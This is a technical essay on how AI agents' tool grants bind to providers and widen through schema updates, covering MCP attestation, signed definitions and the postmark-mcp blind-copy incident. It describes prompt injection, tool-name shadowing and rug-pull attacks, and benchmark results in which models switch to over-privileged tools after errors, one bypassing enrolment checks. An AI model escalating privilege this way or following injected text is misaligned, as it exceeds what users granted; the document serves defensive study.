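Before the agent can send its first report, the user, an administrator, the runtime or the model has to connect the grant "may send mail to the team" to one implementation, a step known as binding. Whoever chooses the implementation also decides which stored credentials the agent's calls use, often without seeing them.

### Two mail providers with the same interface

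Suppose two providers offer `send_team_mail` with the same description and schema, which allows only one specific address in `to`. Provider A logs in to the mail system with a credential that can only send. Provider B's credential can also read every message in the mailbox. As a convenience, B's code replaces the marker `{{last_reply}}` in a message body with the newest message in the mailbox. The schema doesn't show this feature because it only requires the body to be text.

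| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Identical | Identical |
| Stored credential | Can send mail | Can send mail and read the whole mailbox |
| Ordinary Friday report | The team receives it | The team receives it |
| Report containing `{{last_reply}}` | The team receives those characters | The team receives a message from the mailbox |
| An attacker takes over the provider | The attacker can send mail | The attacker can send mail and read all the old messages |

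A company could send a hundred ordinary reports through both providers without noticing a difference. But if an injected instruction got the agent to write the marker into a report, B would send private mail to the team. A gate that checks the tool, the address and the arguments would find nothing wrong.

In Miller's terms, the agent's permission is the same with either provider, but its authority isn't. Let Auth(p) be every effect that can follow from binding the grant to provider p, including whatever p's code could do with the credentials it holds for the job. Replacing p with q adds no authority if

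Auth(q) ⊆ Auth(p)

and leaves authority unchanged if the two sets are equal. Moving from A to B fails this test. Moving from B to A passes it if the same company runs both. If different companies run them, even that move adds something, because a new company can now read the reports.

A matching interface can't establish the condition, because Auth depends on the provider's code and credentials, and the interface determines only which calls the provider accepts.

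Comparing a new provider with the old one has a weakness, though. A company that started with B could replace it with another provider that reads the mailbox, and the swap would pass even though both have too much authority. It is safer to compare the new provider with the grant:

Upper(q) ⊆ Allowed(g)

Here Upper(q) is everything that q's credentials and connections would permit if its code were hostile, and Allowed(g) is the set of effects that grant g covers. B fails because the grant doesn't cover reading mail. A also fails if its credential can send to any address. The company would then need a credential limited to the mailing list, or some reason to trust A's code.

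The same problem appears when agents acquire new resources. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent that is allowed to create a cloud machine. The machine may come with a role that can only read the task's data, or with a much broader identity, and the purchase record can be identical either way. They prove that a monitor that checks only such records can't always determine correctly whether the agent may use what it received. The paper mostly doesn't cover ordinary tool installation, but its reasoning also applies to a monitor that checks only the interface.

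One solution is to quarantine a new resource, use the provider's authenticated records to work out what it can do, and then make a second decision about whether the agent may use it. Missing or ambiguous records never count as permission. Amazon's cloud service already makes a similar separation, where permission to start a machine doesn't include permission to attach a particular role to it. For the Friday report, this would mean looking up what a provider's mail credential can do before the first call.

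### What each chooser knows

| Chooser | Knows most about | Usually can't see | Can be misled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The purpose of the task | The provider's code and credentials | A familiar name, or an interface that shows less than the provider can do |
| Administrator | The company's rules, contracts and credentials | What each task needs | An approval that is out of date |
| Runtime | Registry entries, prices, locations and which providers are working | Whether the entries are true | Stale, missing or false entries |
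| Model | The request and the text of the tool definitions | Who runs the provider, and with which credentials | Descriptions, injected text and error messages |

The user would notice that the report should not go to a competitor, but is unlikely to notice what a credential can do. The Gmail connector that offered only to read mail but could also delete it would have looked harmless to almost anyone. An administrator is in a better position, because the company may have issued the credential and can look up its scopes. But administrators can't always be available when a provider fails on a Friday evening, so software tends to make some of the choices.

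The model has the weakest evidence of the four parties that could pick the implementation. *Exposed by Design* (2026) notes that the model reads tool descriptions as trusted context before it writes the arguments for a call. In effect, the model chooses among providers using descriptions they wrote themselves.

### Leaving the choice to the runtime

Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose that applications request a capability and let the system find a provider. This builds on their earlier proposal for a control layer within or above an ordinary operating system. They use "capability" to mean a description of an outcome, such as `ai.case.summary.generate` for summarising a customer's case, and say it isn't an unforgeable token. A separate delegation record holds the authority, with limits on scope, budget and time that can be tightened but not loosened as one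 agent passes work to another.

In their example, three providers can write the summary: a workflow inside the company in the western United States, a hosted model in the east, and a service where people do the work. The system first removes every provider that breaks a hard constraint, such as authorization, the permitted location of data or a minimum level of trust. If the customer's data must stay in the west, the system removes the hosted model, however cheap or good it is. It then ranks the remaining providers by quality, reliability, speed, cost and similar measures. Filtering first matters because a low price could outweigh a broken constraint in a single combined score.

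The component that chooses the implementation issues a directive that names the provider or a limited set of candidates, the authority the provider may use, and what to do if it fails. The component that runs the work must not expand that authority or drop any of the directive's conditions. It also records which provider and version did the work, since several may have been acceptable.

This structure suits the mail example, but it would distinguish A from B only if somebody made what a provider's credential can access a hard constraint. If the registry lists both as "sends mail to the team", the runtime could choose B because it costs less. Sharma and Shah include stale registries, missing metadata and false advertisement among the ways discovery can fail. They propose a design and report no measurements of how often a runtime following it would choose badly.

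Automatic selection is most likely to add authority after a failure. Suppose the report needs an attachment and A can't send attachments. The runtime might switch to B, and the report would arrive as usual. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) rules this out. It describes agents that keep their identity, memory and code when the model, host machine or chat service changes. Each provider declares its identity and what it supports. Before an action with outside effects, the agent's software checks the task's requirements against what the chosen provider may do. If something is missing, the mismatch "must be explicit and must fail closed", so the system must stop the action and report why, and may not quietly pick another provider.

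They apply similar caution when nobody knows whether an action succeeded. If A loses its connection just after accepting the report, the team may or may not have received it. A provider can continue only if it can check what happened or safely ignore a repeated request. Otherwise it must stop, because trying again might send the report twice. Switching to B wouldn't help, since B has no record of what A did.

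Zhao and Zhao's own system, Enoch, completed five supervised round trips between two runtimes on the first attempt. The trips tested whether the agent's state and tasks survived the change, not whether two providers of the same service had equal authority.

The fail-closed rule allows some fallbacks. Sharma and Shah's directive can list an approved substitute in advance, so a switch to it isn't silent or unplanned. The administrator has to compare the substitute's authority with the grant before listing it, and that comparison is hard to do well during an outage.

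### Do models choose more power than they need?

Many agents have several suitable tools and let the model choose among them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench to test this choice. Each of its 544 scenarios has a task and six tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones, and any of the six can complete the task alone. Two models checked that every tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then discarded doubtful cases. An agent that picks a higher-privilege tool therefore didn't need it to complete the task.

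The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, and a second call to the same tool succeeds. The higher-privilege tools work at once. An agent has five turns. Let U be the set of sufficient tools that the agent hasn't yet ruled out, and p(t) the privilege of tool t. Choosing a tool h counts as over-privileged if

∃ℓ ∈ U: p(ℓ) < p(h)

that is, if a weaker tool that would do the job is still available. For scoring, a single failed call is enough to rule a tool out.

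The case for elastic least privilege draws on this test, in which the eleven models differed widely. Qwen3-8B made over-privileged choices at a rate of 64.9%, GPT-5.2 at 9.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a still lower rate. In one case, Qwen3-4B had to enrol a student in a biology course. It called the normal enrolment tool, got an error with an instruction to retry, and switched to an administrator's tool that bypasses all the enrolment checks.

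Tool errors account for much of the problem. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. This is a risk for runtimes that let the model handle failures, since the model is more likely to choose a broad provider when a narrow one is down. Models were also more likely to bypass a safeguard than to affect more people or systems than necessary. For Qwen3.5-397B, the rates were 45.7% and 13.1%.

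Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. After one such training run, Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7% on a standard test, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. That may be because a request such as enrolling a student isn't harmful. Training aimed directly at over-privileged choices worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% of scenarios with little change on general tests.

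### Showing the model how powerful its tools are

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models. One version added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 8/10". Another told the model to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after an error. A third did both. The label resembles the visible prices in elastic least privilege.

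The table gives percentages of scenarios. "Too early" means the agent used a stronger tool before trying all three ordinary ones. "Safe" means it completed the task without using a stronger tool.

| Model | Too early, no help | Too early, label | Too early, both | Safe, no help | Safe, label | Safe, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 31.2 |
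| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 69.1 | 41.4 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 20.0 |

The label appears much more successful in the first three columns than in the last three. Without the label, when Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and used a stronger one. With the label, it tried all three ordinary tools once each, got three errors and then used the same stronger tool. The benchmark's main measure doesn't count this second run as over-privileged, although calling any of the ordinary tools again would have worked. With both the label and the instruction, the model retried the first tool and finished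 the task.

The original results have the same gap, because Yang and colleagues' measure doesn't count the use of a stronger tool after each ordinary tool has failed once. In the rerun, Kimi K2.5 escalated too early in 18.0% of scenarios without help, but used a stronger tool at some point in 87.3%. The headline rates therefore probably understate how often these models use excess privilege. A low rate can also mean that the agent gave up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, so it completed only 19.9% of the tasks.

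Results for a single model can also vary between studies. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the first study and 12.9% in the second, where it often called tools that didn't exist. Both studies use the same benchmark, with simulated tools and scripted errors, and newer models may behave differently. The general finding that errors lead many models to choose stronger tools seems more reliable than any particular rate.

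### How names and descriptions sway the choice

As a control, Parkinson and colleagues replaced the privilege label with a typical response time, which has nothing to do with privilege. Early use of stronger tools rose by 12.1 percentage points for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 5.7 for Qwen3-8B. For the other six models, the change was too small to be sure of. Part of DeepSeek's increase came from calling tools in scenarios where it had previously called none, but the irrelevant text still changed what the model did. Earlier work cited in their paper also finds that small edits to tool names and descriptions can change which tool a model chooses.

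A provider can therefore try to get more calls through the wording of its description. B could describe itself as the more reliable way to reach the team, and a model that had just received an error from A might choose B because of that description.

A call can also go to the wrong server after the model has chosen the right tool. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* describes tool-name shadowing, in which a malicious server registers a tool under the same name as a legitimate one. If the client keeps a single list of names, it may send the call to the wrong server without warning. A client can prevent this misrouting by storing the server's identity with the tool's name and refusing calls when the pair doesn't match.

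### Checking which provider answers

A registry can give the client a provider's name and address, but the client still has to decide whether to trust them. Hundreds of servers in Kraishan's census moved to a different host under the same registry name. The clearance scheme in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* ties a server to a signing key instead. Before the first call, the client fetches a small signed document from a fixed address on the server, and admits the server only if all of these hold:

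- The document describes an MCP server and carries a signature.
- The signing key is on a list that the company fixed at startup, and hasn't expired.
- The company allows that key to vouch for the level of sensitivity the document claims.
- The signature matches the document's contents.
- The claimed level is at least as high as the job requires.
- If the document lists particular hosts, the server is running on one of them.

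A server can't promote itself by editing the document, because the edit would invalidate the signature. In strict mode, a failed check blocks the connection, while a more permissive mode warns and lets the host proceed.

Metere's main example connects an agent to Google's Gmail server with a closed list of tools, including searching messages and creating drafts. If the model tries to call a tool named `delete_everything`, the client rejects the call before contacting Google. Google publishes no clearance document for the scheme, so the client relies on a signed extension instead. Trust therefore rests on the company that signed the extension, not on a statement by Google.

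Metere had a language model invent ways around the checks. The client refused all 27,025 distinct tool names and all 14,378 forged documents the model produced. These large numbers add little, since the client accepts only exact names and the model had no signing key. The hand-written tests gave a more convincing result by exposing a weakness in an earlier version, which didn't properly tie a document to its host. Metere works for the company that made both the system and the tests.

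Attestation isn't enough to choose between A and B, because both could have valid documents that clear them for confidential data. The document identifies the server, its publisher and the level of data it may handle, but has no field for what the server's mail credential can access. Clearance also applies to the whole server rather than to each tool, and an admitted server can still misbehave within the tools on its list. The next section covers the further problems that arise when the same provider changes the server after admission.

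### Choosing the least-privileged provider

An administrator can combine these remedies into a rule for choosing a provider. First, list the providers whose identity the company has checked and whose service meets the contract, which here means delivering a message to the team. Next, remove any whose possible authority exceeds the grant:

F(g) = { q : q meets the contract of g ∧ Upper(q) ⊆ Allowed(g) }

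The provider chosen from this set F(g) should be one for which no other candidate has strictly less authority. Price and speed can then be used to break ties between candidates with equal authority. If the set is empty, the runtime shouldn't bind the grant until a person changes it or finds a narrower provider.

The set may often be empty, because providers tend to ask for broad credentials. The company could then accept some excess authority, but it has to specify which. One provider might be able to read the address book and another the folder of sent messages. The rule can't rank them, so someone has to judge which would do more damage. The company can avoid much of this work by issuing a narrow credential itself and giving the same one to whichever provider it chooses. It would still need to restrict any other access the provider's code has.

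With this arrangement, the administrator approves the candidates, the runtime picks a working one, and the model gets a single tool called `send_team_mail`. The model can't switch to B when A returns an error. If the agent holds grants for tools with different purposes, such as one that mails the team and one that mails the whole company, the model can still choose badly between them. Labels and instructions may help with that choice if the administrator writes the labels. In a smaller test on two Qwen models, labels kept most of their effect when 30% of the costs were random, so a label in which a provider understated its own privilege might well influence the model's choice.

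## How do routine updates widen what an agent may do?

Providers keep publishing updates after a company has chosen them, and an update can change what a tool allows. Desktop Commander is an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on the user's own computer. In version 0.1.34, its tool `execute_command` took two arguments, the command and a time limit, and rejected calls with any other field. Version 0.1.35 added a third argument, `shell`, which accepts any text and selects the program that interprets the command. Ameur and colleagues found this update by comparing published releases of MCP servers.

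Every call that worked with 0.1.34 still works with 0.1.35, so the update is backward compatible. But suppose the user had approved the tool with a rule that refuses commands containing `rm`, the Unix command for deleting files, and had written that rule with one interpreter in mind. If the update lets the agent name an interpreter in which some other word deletes files, the rule won't catch that word, and the same approval will permit more than it did before.

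After such an update, an agent reads the new definition and can use the new argument in its next call, whereas an ordinary program keeps making the calls its developer wrote. Updates can also make agents less able to complete tasks. Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite 123 MCP servers in the style of real updates, and GPT-5.4's task completion score fell by 13.7% on the rewritten servers. Adding or modifying tools caused the drop, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference. In the version histories of real servers that Liu and colleagues collected, the average numbers of tools and arguments both rose over time.

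### Compatibility and non-amplification

Let [S] be the set of all calls that the old schema S accepts, and [S′] the set that the new schema S′ accepts. The update is backward compatible if

[S] ⊆ [S′]

which means that every old call is still valid. This protects whoever makes the calls from unexpected errors.

The person who gave the approval needs an inclusion in the opposite direction, though only for the arguments that matter. Ameur and colleagues call an argument authority-bearing if its value can decide what the tool acts on, where data goes, on whose behalf the tool acts, or how it runs. `shell` is authority-bearing, and so is `cc` in the mail tool. A minimum price in a search for train tickets, which is one of the arguments added in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, only filters the results. Let K be the set of authority-bearing arguments, and π_K[S] the set of all combinations of values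 that they take in accepted calls. The update is non-amplifying if

π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

so the new schema permits no combination that the old one ruled out.

If a call leaves out an argument, the calculation uses the default declared in the schema. If the schema declares no default, the calculation uses ⊥, which means that the server sets the value.

Take the version of `send_team_mail` that accepts only the team's address in `to` and rejects undeclared fields. No call can include `cc`, so the only possible pair of values for `to` and `cc` is

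π_{to, cc}[S] = { (team, ⊥) }

After the update that adds an optional `cc` accepting any text, the possible pairs are

π_{to, cc}[S′] = { (team, ⊥) } ∪ { (team, x) : x is any text }

The new set still contains the old pair and nothing else about the schema has changed, so old calls still work and the update is compatible. But the new set also contains a pair that the old one didn't, the team with a competitor's address, so the update is amplifying.

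For a change that only narrows, suppose `to` at first accepts two mailing lists, the team's and the managers', and an update removes the second. Then

π_to[S] = { team, managers }  and  π_to[S′] = { team }

The new set lies inside the old one, so the update is non-amplifying and the agent can't do anything it couldn't do before. The update isn't compatible, though, because a call that mails the managers now fails.

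| Change to `send_team_mail` | Do all old calls still work? | Does the agent gain authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Optional `cc` added | Yes | Yes |
| Required `cc` added | No | Yes |
| `to` loses one of its two lists | No | No |
| Optional `priority` added, which the client has marked as harmless | Yes | No |

### When should the client ask again?

Ameur and colleagues turned the second inclusion into a rule for keeping or suspending an approval, and built it into a proxy, a program that passes messages between the client and the server. The proxy can use a client-side list of arguments that somebody has judged harmless. By default there is no list, and the proxy treats every argument as authority-bearing. A server therefore can't hide a new destination behind an innocent name, but a harmless argument like `priority` also leads to a question.

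When a server publishes a new definition of an approved tool, the proxy goes through these steps:

1. If the server's identity has changed, it suspends the approval.
2. If somebody has since marked one of the tool's arguments as harmless, it suspends the approval.
3. If the tool's own risk hints have got worse, for example because it no longer claims to be read-only, it suspends the approval.
4. If the schema is identical and only the description or title has changed, it keeps the approval.
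5. If the old schema contains conditions that link several arguments, or refers to a definition the proxy can't find, it suspends the approval, because it can't check the arguments one by one.
6. It then compares each argument not marked harmless. It suspends the approval if a schema that rejected undeclared fields has gained a new argument or now accepts undeclared ones, if an argument has become optional or newly accepts an empty value, if a default has changed, if a required argument or one with a default has disappeared, or if it can't confirm that all the new values were possible before.
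7. If it has found no reason to stop, it ties the approval to the new schema and adds a signed entry to its log.

While an approval is suspended, the proxy hides the tool from the model and refuses calls to it. The user can approve the new version, tighten the limits on its arguments, or reject it. If a later release fits within the schema the user last approved, the suspension ends without further approval from the user.

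Some of these conditions are less obvious than a new `cc`. If an update makes `to` optional, the agent can omit it and the server picks the recipients. Removing `to` has the same effect, even though it looks like a narrowing. The fifth step covers cases such as a tool that requires either an `id` or a `full_path`. A call could already omit one of them, but if an update drops the requirement, it can omit both. Checking each argument separately would miss this change.

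A provider could also add `cc` in two steps. The first update makes the schema accept undeclared fields, and the second declares `cc`. The schema already permits a field of that name after the first update, so comparing the two updated versions shows no widening. The proxy therefore stops at the first update.

This leaves a gap for a server whose schema already accepted undeclared fields. By the definitions above, such a schema allows `cc` with any value, so the proxy keeps the approval when the server later declares `cc`, even though the old server probably ignored the field and the new one sends mail to the address in it.

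If each update the proxy accepts is non-amplifying, a long series of them is too, because each set of values lies inside the one before:

π_K[Sₙ] ⊆ … ⊆ π_K[S₁] ⊆ π_K[S₀]

Many small updates therefore can't add up to a large widening. Ameur and colleagues checked this reasoning with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof assumes that the proxy decides every step correctly, which is harder to guarantee. No algorithm can decide inclusion for all schemas, and the library they started from wrongly approved 37 of 314 widenings in a test with known answers. The researchers corrected its handling of true-or-false arguments and added a search for counterexamples, which brought the errors to zero.

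A second test showed a flaw in the rule. Among 600 artificial schema changes, 330 were amplifying, and the version of the rule that the paper's reviewers saw let 27 of them through. Of these, 24 had removed an argument that was required or had a default. The corrected rule let none of the 330 through, nor any of the 333 amplifying changes in a fresh set. It also suspended 46% of the harmless changes. That rate depends on the artificial mix, but the rule clearly errs towards suspending changes. The proxy checks each changed tool once per change, which takes a median of 22 milliseconds and took 10.5 seconds in the worst case, and it applies the old schema in the meantime.

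### The evidence from published releases

Ameur and colleagues tested whether such widenings occur in practice by installing successive releases of MCP server packages and requesting the tool list from each. They sampled 657 releases, of which 604, from 39 packages, returned a list. Some of the packages are official servers, which the MCP project publishes as reference examples. The others are the 15 most downloaded third-party packages that met the technical conditions of the test. A "changed schema" below means one tool whose schema differs between two successive releases.

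| | Official servers | Third-party servers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of successive releases | 337 | 228 | 565 |
| Changed schemas | 87 | 1,110 | 1,197 |
| Compatible changes | 63 | 517 | 580 |
| Compatible changes that widened something | 34 | 378 | 412 |
| Questions under the proposed rule | 40 | 605 | 645 |

71% of the compatible changes let the agent pass a value that the earlier schema rejected. Most of these would worry few people, since the count treats every argument as carrying authority. The tool gained an argument in 167 of the compatible changes, and the schema began to accept undeclared fields in 129.

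Fewer changes, at least 76, add or widen an argument with real authority. A program that looked for suspicious argument names flagged 84 changes. The researchers confirmed 66 of them and found ten that the program had missed. Besides `shell`, examples include `target_project_id` in a tool for GitLab and `webhookUrl` in Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages. The `webhookUrl` argument gives the address where the server should send data.

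The 84 flagged changes came from only six servers, all third-party. Two packages account for 62. One, which automates mobile phones, added two arguments for local file paths to 37 of its tools. The other, which tracks software errors, added the address of a regional server to 15. When the researchers repeatedly redrew the packages at random, the flagged share of compatible changes ranged from 3.5% to 25.2%, so their sample's 14.5% isn't a usable estimate for MCP servers in general. The pilot does show that some popular servers widen tools this way in updates that a compatibility check would accept.

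The figure of 76 also depends on people's judgement. Two authors separately labelled 176 arguments and agreed on 84%, and a third settled the disagreements. They had discarded an earlier round of labelling because it interpreted authority too narrowly in terms of structure. The figure of 412 does not depend on these labels. To check the rule's silent decisions, the researchers generated 55,003 calls from new schemas that the proxy had accepted, and found that all of them were valid under the old schemas too.

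A separate demonstration replayed six of the real widenings, including `shell` and `webhookUrl`. A rule based on compatibility kept all six approvals, while the proposed rule suspended them. The replay used only the published tool lists and didn't run the servers. No test so far has combined the proxy with a live model.

### Comparing the number of questions

| Condition for keeping an approval | Questions about approved tools | Changes that pass without a question |
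|---|---|---|
| The whole definition is identical | 2,004 | None in the definition |
| The schema is identical | 1,197 | New descriptions and titles |
| Every call the new schema accepts was valid before | 693 | Also narrower schemas, and some changes to omitted values |
| The proposed rule | 645 | New descriptions, and schemas that add no possible values |
| Every old call is still valid | 617 | All 412 compatible widenings |
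| The proposed rule, applied only to arguments with suspicious names | 413 | Also widenings of arguments with innocent names |

The proposed rule produces 645 questions for the user, only 28 more than the compatibility rule, and they are much more useful. The compatibility rule prompts the user about updates that break old calls, and many of those updates take authority away. Under the proposed rule, 412 of the questions concern updates that a compatibility check would have allowed without prompting the user.

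Checking argument names avoids another 232 questions, but the list of names is unreliable. It missed `saveScript`, which Ameur and colleagues judged authority-bearing, and in a staged test it missed a deployment tool whose `env` argument could newly select a different environment. A company could reduce the questions more safely by having someone mark which arguments are harmless on the few servers it uses.

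All these rules would also require questions about the 907 tools that the servers added over the period. That brings the total to 1,552 questions for the proposed rule and 2,911 for pinning the whole definition, which means accepting only the exact version approved. Under the proposed rule, the third-party packages produced between two and three questions per update, while the official ones produced about one question every eight updates. Approval fatigue would therefore mostly affect people who use fast-changing third-party tools, who also have the most to check.

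The extra questions that pinning requires do provide some protection. The proposed rule skips the question in the 807 cases where only the description or title changed, but a new description can carry a prompt injection. *MCP-38* describes a common form of "rug pull", an attack in which a trusted tool becomes malicious: a server passes review with harmless descriptions and then replaces them. A gate that enforces the grant limits what such a description can achieve, but without one, skipping those 807 questions significantly reduces protection. The proposed rule also keeps the approval when a provider changes a tool's behaviour and narrows its schema in the same release, whereas a pin would at least have drawn attention to the update.

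### Signed definitions

A pin can reveal that a definition has changed but not who changed it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that providers sign each tool definition, including its name, description, schema, version number and required permissions. The client checks the signature with a separately obtained copy of the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails. An attacker who copies a well-known tool's name and description can't produce a valid signature without the provider's private key.

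The client then compares the definition with the one the user approved. It asks for approval if the tool is new or has a higher version number. If the version number is the same but the content has changed, it records possible tampering and asks again. If the server presents an older version than the approved one, the client follows the company's policy, which might be to allow it, warn about it or block it. A provider can also include a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its backend's published interface, so that changing the interface also requires a new version.

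The company would learn that the new version of the mail tool, with `cc`, came from the same provider, and would have to approve it before the agent could use it. It would also have to approve a corrected spelling in the description, and the version that removed the managers' list. Every change to a definition requires a new version and every new version requires an approval, so the releases in Ameur and colleagues' pilot would produce at least 2,004 questions, the number a full pin produces. Bhatt and colleagues recognise that repeated approvals could burden users, and that the scheme helps only if many providers and clients adopt it. They published code to show that the scheme can work, but didn't measure how many questions it produces or how people answer them.

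A client could combine the two approaches, using the signature to establish who published an update and the inclusion test to decide whether the update needs a person's attention. A signature on a definition doesn't reveal changes to the code behind an unchanged interface, a problem discussed in the next section.

### What MCP and its clients do now

MCP servers can announce changes to clients. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog (2026), a client under the July revision opens a stream called `subscriptions/listen` and specifies which notices to receive, such as `toolsListChanged`. The server first confirms which of these it will send (Model Context Protocol, *Notification Subscriptions*). A client that doesn't subscribe can still request the tool list again at any time. Each list now includes how long, in milliseconds, the client may treat it as fresh, so a client may keep showing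 the model an old definition for a while after the server has changed it.

These notices help a client keep its list up to date, but a notice that the list has changed doesn't show whether a tool gained a `cc` argument or only had a comma added to its description. The client has to fetch the new list and compare it with the old one, and the changelog adds no requirement to ask the user afterwards. According to the changelog, schemas may now also use any keyword of the current JSON Schema standard, including conditions that link arguments, which may make the comparison harder. Under the proposed rule, the proxy stops and asks whenever an old schema contains such a condition, which was rare in the pilot.

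Ameur and colleagues' survey at the end of September found little sign of such comparisons. The official MCP libraries for TypeScript and Python pass on a change notice only if the developer has written code to receive it, and then accept calls that use the wider schema. Vercel's AI SDK, another library for building agents, can report that a tool has changed if the developer turns this on, but the report doesn't show whether the change widened or narrowed the tool. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fetches the new tool list when a server announces a change, and its permission rules match tools by name. The scanner mcp-scan compared only tool descriptions, so it gave no warning when only the schema widened. A later release removed that comparison too.

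ChatGPT, which wasn't in the survey, has a stricter arrangement for companies. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, when an administrator approves a server, ChatGPT creates a "frozen" snapshot of its tools and their inputs. Later changes take effect only after an administrator reviews and publishes them. On the plans for large organisations and universities, new tools are off by default, and the administrator sees a comparison of the old and new versions of existing ones. Public plugins work similarly. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer, jbrodriguez, asked why a small change to one description had never appeared in ChatGPT. The reply explained that published definitions are reviewed snapshots, and that even a new description needs a new version and another review.

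With this arrangement, the model would still receive the old three-argument definition of `send_team_mail` after the provider added `cc`, so nothing would prompt it to supply the new argument. OpenAI says compatible updates, such as a new optional argument, may continue to work without a review, but doesn't say whether ChatGPT would refuse a call that included the new argument. The snapshot also covers only the definitions. A reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* points out that calls still go to the provider's live server.

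Freezing can also interrupt the agent's work. If the provider makes an incompatible change, calls can fail until an administrator refreshes the tools, so the Friday report might stop arriving. ChatGPT doesn't notify the administrator that a review is due.

Registries could make this easier. In Kraishan's census, 40.6% of servers with several versions had at some point rewritten a description or moved to a different host without changing any identifier. Kraishan recommends that the registry store a version history of tool definitions, publish the differences in a form clients can process, and treat a move to a new host as needing fresh consent. Servers with such silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious security finding in an automated scan. This may only mean that careless developers both make silent changes and write insecure code, and a manual check confirmed just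 56% of a sample of the scanner's findings. Even so, frequent silent changes might be an easy-to-check reason to look at a server more closely.

### Browser extensions and phone apps

Browsers have faced this problem with extensions. They disable an extension when an update adds a permission, as Ameur and colleagues note, and Chrome keeps it off until the user accepts the new permission. Users therefore have to approve an update only when it expands what the extension may do. The same principle is behind Ameur and colleagues' own rule and Progent's treatment of policy changes.

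The rule gives developers a reason to request broad permissions in the first version, because they could lose users by requesting more later. Many extensions do request too much. *A Security Analysis of Browser Extensions* (2014) scanned 9,558 of the most popular Chrome extensions and found several that requested more privileges than they used, and *EmPoWeb* (2019) cites other studies with similar results. These findings don't establish that the update rule is the cause, since developers may request too much out of convenience.

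Since version 6.0, Android has required apps to ask for each sensitive permission when they first need it. But to limit the number of prompts, Android also sorts permissions into groups, and once a user has granted one permission in a group, an update can add others from that group without asking. The group for text messages, for example, includes both reading and sending them. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) examined apps with several versions in AndroZoo, a large research collection of Android apps, and found that 17% had gained permissions this way. Tests on a device running Android 16 confirmed that updates can still add permissions without a prompt in every group of sensitive permissions, and that the settings show no sign of the change.

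Requests for more permissions were common even before that. In *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store*, Taylor and Martinovic (2016) tracked apps for 20 months and found that about 25,000 asked for additional sensitive permissions every three months. That was less than 2% of the more than 1.6 million apps in the store, but popular apps were more likely to ask, so the share of users affected may well have been higher.

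An approval tied to a tool's name works much like an Android permission group, because it also covers whatever the provider later adds under that name. Asking for approval again only when the schema widens avoids this but has the same weakness as Chrome's rule. A provider that includes a `cc` field in its first release, or publishes a schema that accepts undeclared fields, gets one broad approval and never has to widen the schema.

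Comparing each version with the grant, instead of with the previous version, would remove that advantage. If the grant is "may send mail to the team", the gate in front of the mail server can refuse any `cc` value except the team's address, whichever release introduced the argument. The company then has to make a decision only when somebody wants to copy in an outsider. Ameur and colleagues' proxy can already apply such limits to individual calls, but they leave open how to use these limits when deciding whether an update needs approval. The gate must also refuse arguments the grant doesn't mention, such as `webhookUrl`, because whoever wrote the grant wasn't thinking of them. It must require an explicit `to` in every call, because otherwise an update that made `to` optional would let the server set the report's recipients.

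## What protects a grant when the code changes but the interface does not?

A gate can check every argument of a call and still pass the call to code that does something extra with it. This happened in September 2025 to users of `postmark-mcp`, an MCP server that let agents send mail through the delivery company Postmark. The server was published on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. According to the security firm Koi, which discovered the attack, the first fifteen versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put an outsider's address in the blind-copy field of every message. Nothing else changed, so agents called the same tool with the same arguments and got the usual confirmation.

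The package's developer copied the code from Postmark's public repository and published it under the same name. Postmark says it had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident and that its mail service remained secure. When Koi asked the developer for an explanation, he deleted the package from npm without replying. Installed copies kept working and sending mail to the outsider.

Koi guesses that the outsider received 3,000 to 15,000 messages a day. Based on 1,500 downloads a week, it assumes that about 300 organisations used the package and each sent 10 to 50 messages a day. But The Hacker News (2025) counts only 1,643 downloads in total. It also reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the bad version on 17 September. If those dates are right, the fifteen good versions came out within about two days, which doesn't fit Koi's warning about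 tools that behave well for months. Koi's estimate also deserves some caution because the company sells a product against such attacks. Postmark's account of how the attack worked agrees with Koi's.

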